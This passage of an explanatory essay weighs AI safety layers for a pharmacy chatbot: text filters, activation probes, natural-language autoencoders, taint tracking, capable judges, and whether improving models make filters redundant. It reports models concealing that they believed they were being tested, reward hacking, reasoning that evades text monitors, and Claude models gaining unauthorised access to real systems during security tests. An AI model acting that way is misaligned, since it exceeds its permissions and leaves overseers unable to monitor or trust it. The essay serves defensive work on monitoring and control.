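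The published cryptographic results of autumn 2026 don't break this puzzle. The proof doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose refutation Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It doesn't use lattices either, so Anthropic's November results on lattice cryptography don't affect it.

The lattice results could matter later. A large quantum computer could find the primes and skip the wait, and researchers have built newer puzzles from a lattice problem called learning with errors, which they hope will resist quantum computers. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the algorithm doesn't break current US standards, but it expected the attack to improve. Whether the attack will ever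 work on the newer puzzles depends on which lattices they use.

The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. If one of them made it easy to find the primes on an ordinary computer, the proof would need a different puzzle. That would remove one argument that filters can't be reliable, but it wouldn't make them reliable.

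### Reading the model's internal activity

The premise that a filter can't see inside the model doesn't hold for monitors that read the model's activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. If a model has to work out a concealed request before acting on it, its activations should contain some trace of the request, which a probe might detect.

The theorem on input filters doesn't rule out monitors with access to the model's internals, and Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs such access. Experiments are needed to show whether these monitors work well enough.

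Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic runs monitors of this kind in production but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months over its older aim of fully explaining neural networks. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

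One reason for the urgency is that a model's text may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a filter that reads only text will have less evidence, even with plenty of computing time. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

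Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a way to turn activations into readable text. It works as follows:

1. A language model called the verbaliser receives a list of activations, a, and writes a description of it.
2. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces its own list of activations, â.
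3. Training adjusts both models to bring â as close to a as possible.

The description succeeds only if it carries the information in the original list. Researchers used the method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with other methods.

Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, though, whether or not they are true, so a monitor can't assume each one is true. Describing the activations at every token would also take far more compute than writing the reply, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes. The method suits audits, or exchanges already flagged by a check that uses less compute.

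Probes use little enough compute to run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models earn a high score by cheating on a task, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be welcome. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a simpler monitor that uses individual neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

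The pharmacy, which rents its model, can only ask the vendor which of these checks are running.

### Limits that don't depend on reading the model

Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that no internal monitor can be completely sound if it probes for concepts that people have defined in words. A language model computes with lists of numbers, and translating those numbers into words loses information, so such a probe may miss what the model is doing.

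Mickens therefore wants protection that doesn't depend on interpreting the model. One method is taint tracking, in which software marks all data that came from the model and follows it through the system. The designer lists in advance what marked data may never influence. The pharmacy could let the model's output start a reservation but never change the leaflet database, and the rule would hold whatever the model was computing and however it worded its request. The software that enforces the rule could still contain bugs, and the designer might leave something off the list.

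This is the strongest form of safety outside the model, but like the preconditions in a written flow, it controls actions and not replies. To protect the visitor in distress, something still has to judge the model's replies or replace them.

### A judge as capable as the model

Marinov and Fitzgerald acknowledge that the theorem on input filters doesn't rule out a filter as capable as the model it guards. An attacker might still find messages that fool such a filter. Ball and colleagues respond that if a filter that capable is also trustworthy, the company could use it in place of the untrusted model, and if it isn't, somebody has to check the filter.

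In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for other systems. They accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. In response, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted system, since the two would probably cost about the same to run.

The dilemma is serious, but it assumes that a model must be trusted either completely or not at all. A judge that can only answer "allow" or "block" may pass a dangerous reply or stop a good one, but it can't write a dangerous reply itself. A company might reasonably trust a model with that job before trusting it to talk to customers. A system designed only to explain and assess might also make a poor assistant.

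Two imperfect systems can be safer together than either is alone. Suppose the model answers 1% of harmful requests and the judge misses 1% of harmful replies. If their mistakes were independent, only one harmful request in 10,000 would succeed. If both had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes, one in 100 would succeed, the same as without the judge. Attackers look for requests on which both fail, so a low average error rate offers less protection than it seems to.

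A company could save money by running the capable judge only on exchanges that a cheaper check had flagged. But if that check reads only text, the theorem applies to it, and any attack that gets past it also bypasses the judge. An internal probe is a better first check because it doesn't rely only on text and because it costs less.

### Whether better models make the layer redundant

The opposite view is that developers should put good judgement into the model, and that the layer will become an unnecessary expense as they succeed. Some comparisons of the same model with and without a layer support this. In the NeMo Guardrails experiments, the checks raised the share of harmful prompts blocked by 73 percentage points for text-davinci-003 but only about 6 for gpt-3.5-turbo, which was much better at refusing them by itself. PANGeA, a role-playing toolkit, likewise improved a small Llama model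 far more than GPT-4. The NeMo Guardrails paper also warns against relying on its toolkit alone.

As models improve, the share of remaining failures that a layer removes may shrink much less than the number it removes. The NeMo checks stopped about 96% of the harmful prompts that text-davinci-003 would otherwise have let through. The better model, gpt-3.5-turbo, would have let fewer through, and the checks still stopped about 86% of those.

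SecureBio recently tested how two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra handled requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI's classifiers provided nearly all the protection for the early variant but added none for the updated one. The result covers only one kind of request, so it doesn't show that the classifiers had become unnecessary for others.

Meanwhile, the layer's false alarms don't fall just because the model has improved. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and that the layer stops 90% of the harmful replies the model would give but also blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges, or about 500:

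| Harmful requests the model declines by itself | Harmful replies without the layer | Harmful replies the layer stops | Harmless exchanges blocked for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 6 |
| 99% | 10 | 9 | 56 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.9 | 555 |

The layer in the last row blocks 555 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. That may be justified if the harm is a usable recipe for a biological weapon, but not if it is an insult. As models improve, the layer should therefore become redundant for minor harms first, and operators could then reserve it for the most serious ones.

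Anthropic still works on its checks for the most serious harms. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding weaknesses in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. In October 2026 the company announced that it had met its goal of matching the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. The comparison used bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from April to September, so Anthropic evidently didn't regard the training of its newest models as a substitute for these checks.

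Training also has weaknesses that a test of refusals can miss. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which would leave a filter with less to catch. Shone and Dunlap examined models that others had trained to forget cybersecurity material, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hidden knowledge might be recoverable, so a model's failure on a test of the subject isn't enough reason for an operator to drop an output filter.

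A capable model may also misjudge what it is allowed to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests deliberately ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models access to the internet. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that Anthropic couldn't yet rely on the models' judgement alone. A properly isolated network would probably have prevented the harm, but the incidents don't show that the missing safeguards would have.

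Even a model with excellent judgement would need part of the moderator layer, because it can judge only what it receives. It can consider the visitor's earlier remark only if the layer passes it on. It also can't know which branch has the medicine in stock, or whether a pharmacist is free to talk, unless the pharmacy's software supplies that information.
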